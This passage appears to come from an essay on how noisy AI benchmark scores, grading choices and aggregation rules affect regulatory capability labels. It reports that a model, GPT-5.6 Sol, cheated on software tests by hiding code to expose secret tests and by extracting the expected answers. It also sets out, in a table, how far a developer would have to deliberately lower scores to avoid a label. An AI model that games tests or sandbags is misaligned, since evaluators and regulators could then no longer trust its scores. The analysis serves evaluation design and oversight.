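where each V is the validity of one stage, from 0 to 1. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and couldn't calculate the total for any of five well-known benchmark configurations. The missing part was V₃, which Caban defines as agreement between graders. Most of these benchmarks grade with a single fixed rule, so there is no second grader to disagree. Such a rule can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. If it only looks for the word "Paris", it will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

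The bound is of limited use for labels because it doesn't distinguish faults that raise scores from faults that lower them. A fault that gives unearned passes and one that blocks correct answers could produce the same V, but near a threshold they push the label in opposite directions. An evaluator needs to know how many points each fault adds or removes.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 included no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share may not hold for the whole field. Without such a measure, readers can't tell how much a score depends on who graded it. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, one such measure, whenever the grades decide whether a developer may deploy a system.

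### Which rules are easiest to game

Developers who want to avoid a label have a reason to produce low scores, and some rules for combining scores make this easier than others. Suppose a model would score 80 on each of six tests, and the threshold is 55, applied either to each test or to the average.

| Rule | The least a developer has to do to lose the label |
|---|---|
| All six passed | score 54 on one test |
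| Arithmetic mean, with no score below 25 | score 24 on one test |
| Harmonic mean | score 21 on one test |
| Geometric mean | score 8 on one test |
| At least 4 of 6 passed | score 54 on three tests |
| Arithmetic mean | score 4 on two tests |
| Any passed | score 54 on all six tests |

An "all" rule is the easiest to game, and an "any" rule is the hardest, but it also raises the most false alarms. A plain average is also hard to game because one failed test doesn't outweigh five good results. With requirement sets, a developer has to fail at least one test in every set to avoid the label, so a single failure is enough if all the sets share that test.

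In Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, the combined score is more robust to a change in one benchmark result than the first minimum score is. OpenAI's o1-mini has a combined score of 2.525. To bring it below 0.993 by lowering only the GPQA-diamond result, OpenAI would have to cut that result from 60% to about 13%, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test and would look suspicious. But a drop on MMLU-Pro from 74% to just under 65% would put the model below the first minimum score and end the testing.

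They expect developers to avoid this because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model, which would hurt the developer's reputation. This seems right for general benchmarks, which companies advertise, but the argument is much weaker for tests of help with weapons, where a low score wouldn't put customers off. Their other safeguards don't depend on reputation. They would forbid developers to train on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count. They think agent tests are the easiest to run badly on purpose because there are more choices to make in setting them up.

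### When a scoring convention decides the label

Evaluators also have to decide how to turn answers into a score. Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, scored over 2,800 students on one test both by the number of correct answers and by an ability estimate from an item response model. The two methods gave the same pass or fail result for 93.3% of the students and different results for the other 192.

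The choice mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if its cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. These attempts included hiding code in interim submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and extracting source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the resulting 11.3-hour estimate is 5 to 40 hours.

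Suppose a regulator had set a threshold at 50 hours. Under METR's usual convention, the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, so the label clearly seems not to apply to the model. Under either of the other conventions, the best estimate is above the threshold. A confidence interval covers random error under a chosen convention, but not the uncertainty about which convention to choose.

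None of the three conventions is plainly right. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have managed honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and METR had few of those. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The best convention may also depend on the label, since breaking into a test's hidden files is some evidence of the skill a cyber label describes.

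METR used other evidence to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't Critical in self-improvement. Benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of other leading models. Relying on this evidence is reasonable when the threshold is so far away, although part of it came from OpenAI, which the label would have burdened. Closer to a threshold, METR would have needed to decide how to treat cheating before seeing the results.

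### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is an "undetermined" category for scores too close to the threshold to label reliably. In the Joint Research Centre's example, a regulator could set this band so that a model exactly at the threshold had a 5% chance of scoring above the band and a 5% chance of scoring below it. With the larger noise, the band would run from 0.57 to 1.42 and contain six of the 33 models, including GPT-4o. The regulator would still have to decide which duties apply to those six. If none apply, a developer gains from noisy tests, because more noise widens the band.

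A margin below the line avoids that incentive. The regulator labels every model that scores at least 0.57, so uncertain cases go against the developer. Twelve models then get the label instead of nine, and the developers of the three extra models may face unnecessary duties. Labels near the new line are as unstable as before. Llama 3.1 405B, at 0.523, would now get the label 43% of the time. But a model that scores below 0.57 by chance usually has a true score well below 0.993, so the remaining errors are mostly false alarms. A margin is therefore the better choice when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

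Repeated runs reduce random error slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Rudner estimated that halving the standard error would raise the reading test's accuracy from 81% to 91%, and that halving it again would add only 4 points. Models close to a threshold need the most runs. If errors are independent between runs, reducing the chance of a wrong label to 5% would take about 14 runs of every benchmark for Qwen2.5-72B and about 70 for Mistral Large. Long agent tasks or expert-led attacks would cost far too much to repeat that often.

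The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-72B does not receive the label in a third of single evaluations, but a developer who could run three evaluations and report the lowest result would avoid it about 70% of the time.

Evaluators could instead publish a probability with the label, such as a 42% chance that Mistral Large's true score is above the threshold, using the test as the only evidence. A regulator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm would apply the label to any model with a chance above 10%, which includes Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro. However, a precise percentage can look reliable even when the formula behind it accounts poorly for errors. The same formula gives DeepSeek-R1 almost no chance of qualifying, because it allows for random noise but not for a broken run.

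Publishing the evaluation profile beside the label is the best defence against such errors. In the Joint Research Centre's table, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 80.5% on HumanEval but 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. Readers of that row can suspect that the MMLU-Pro run failed, even though Hobbhahn and colleagues named only DeepSeek-R1 as a special case.

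An attacker could also use a full profile of hazard test results to learn which model helps with which step, and developers can see from it which test they could most easily fail on purpose. A developer can limit both problems by giving the complete profile to the regulator and an independent evaluator and publishing a version without the sensitive details. The public then has to trust that the regulator and evaluator looked for scores like QwQ's.
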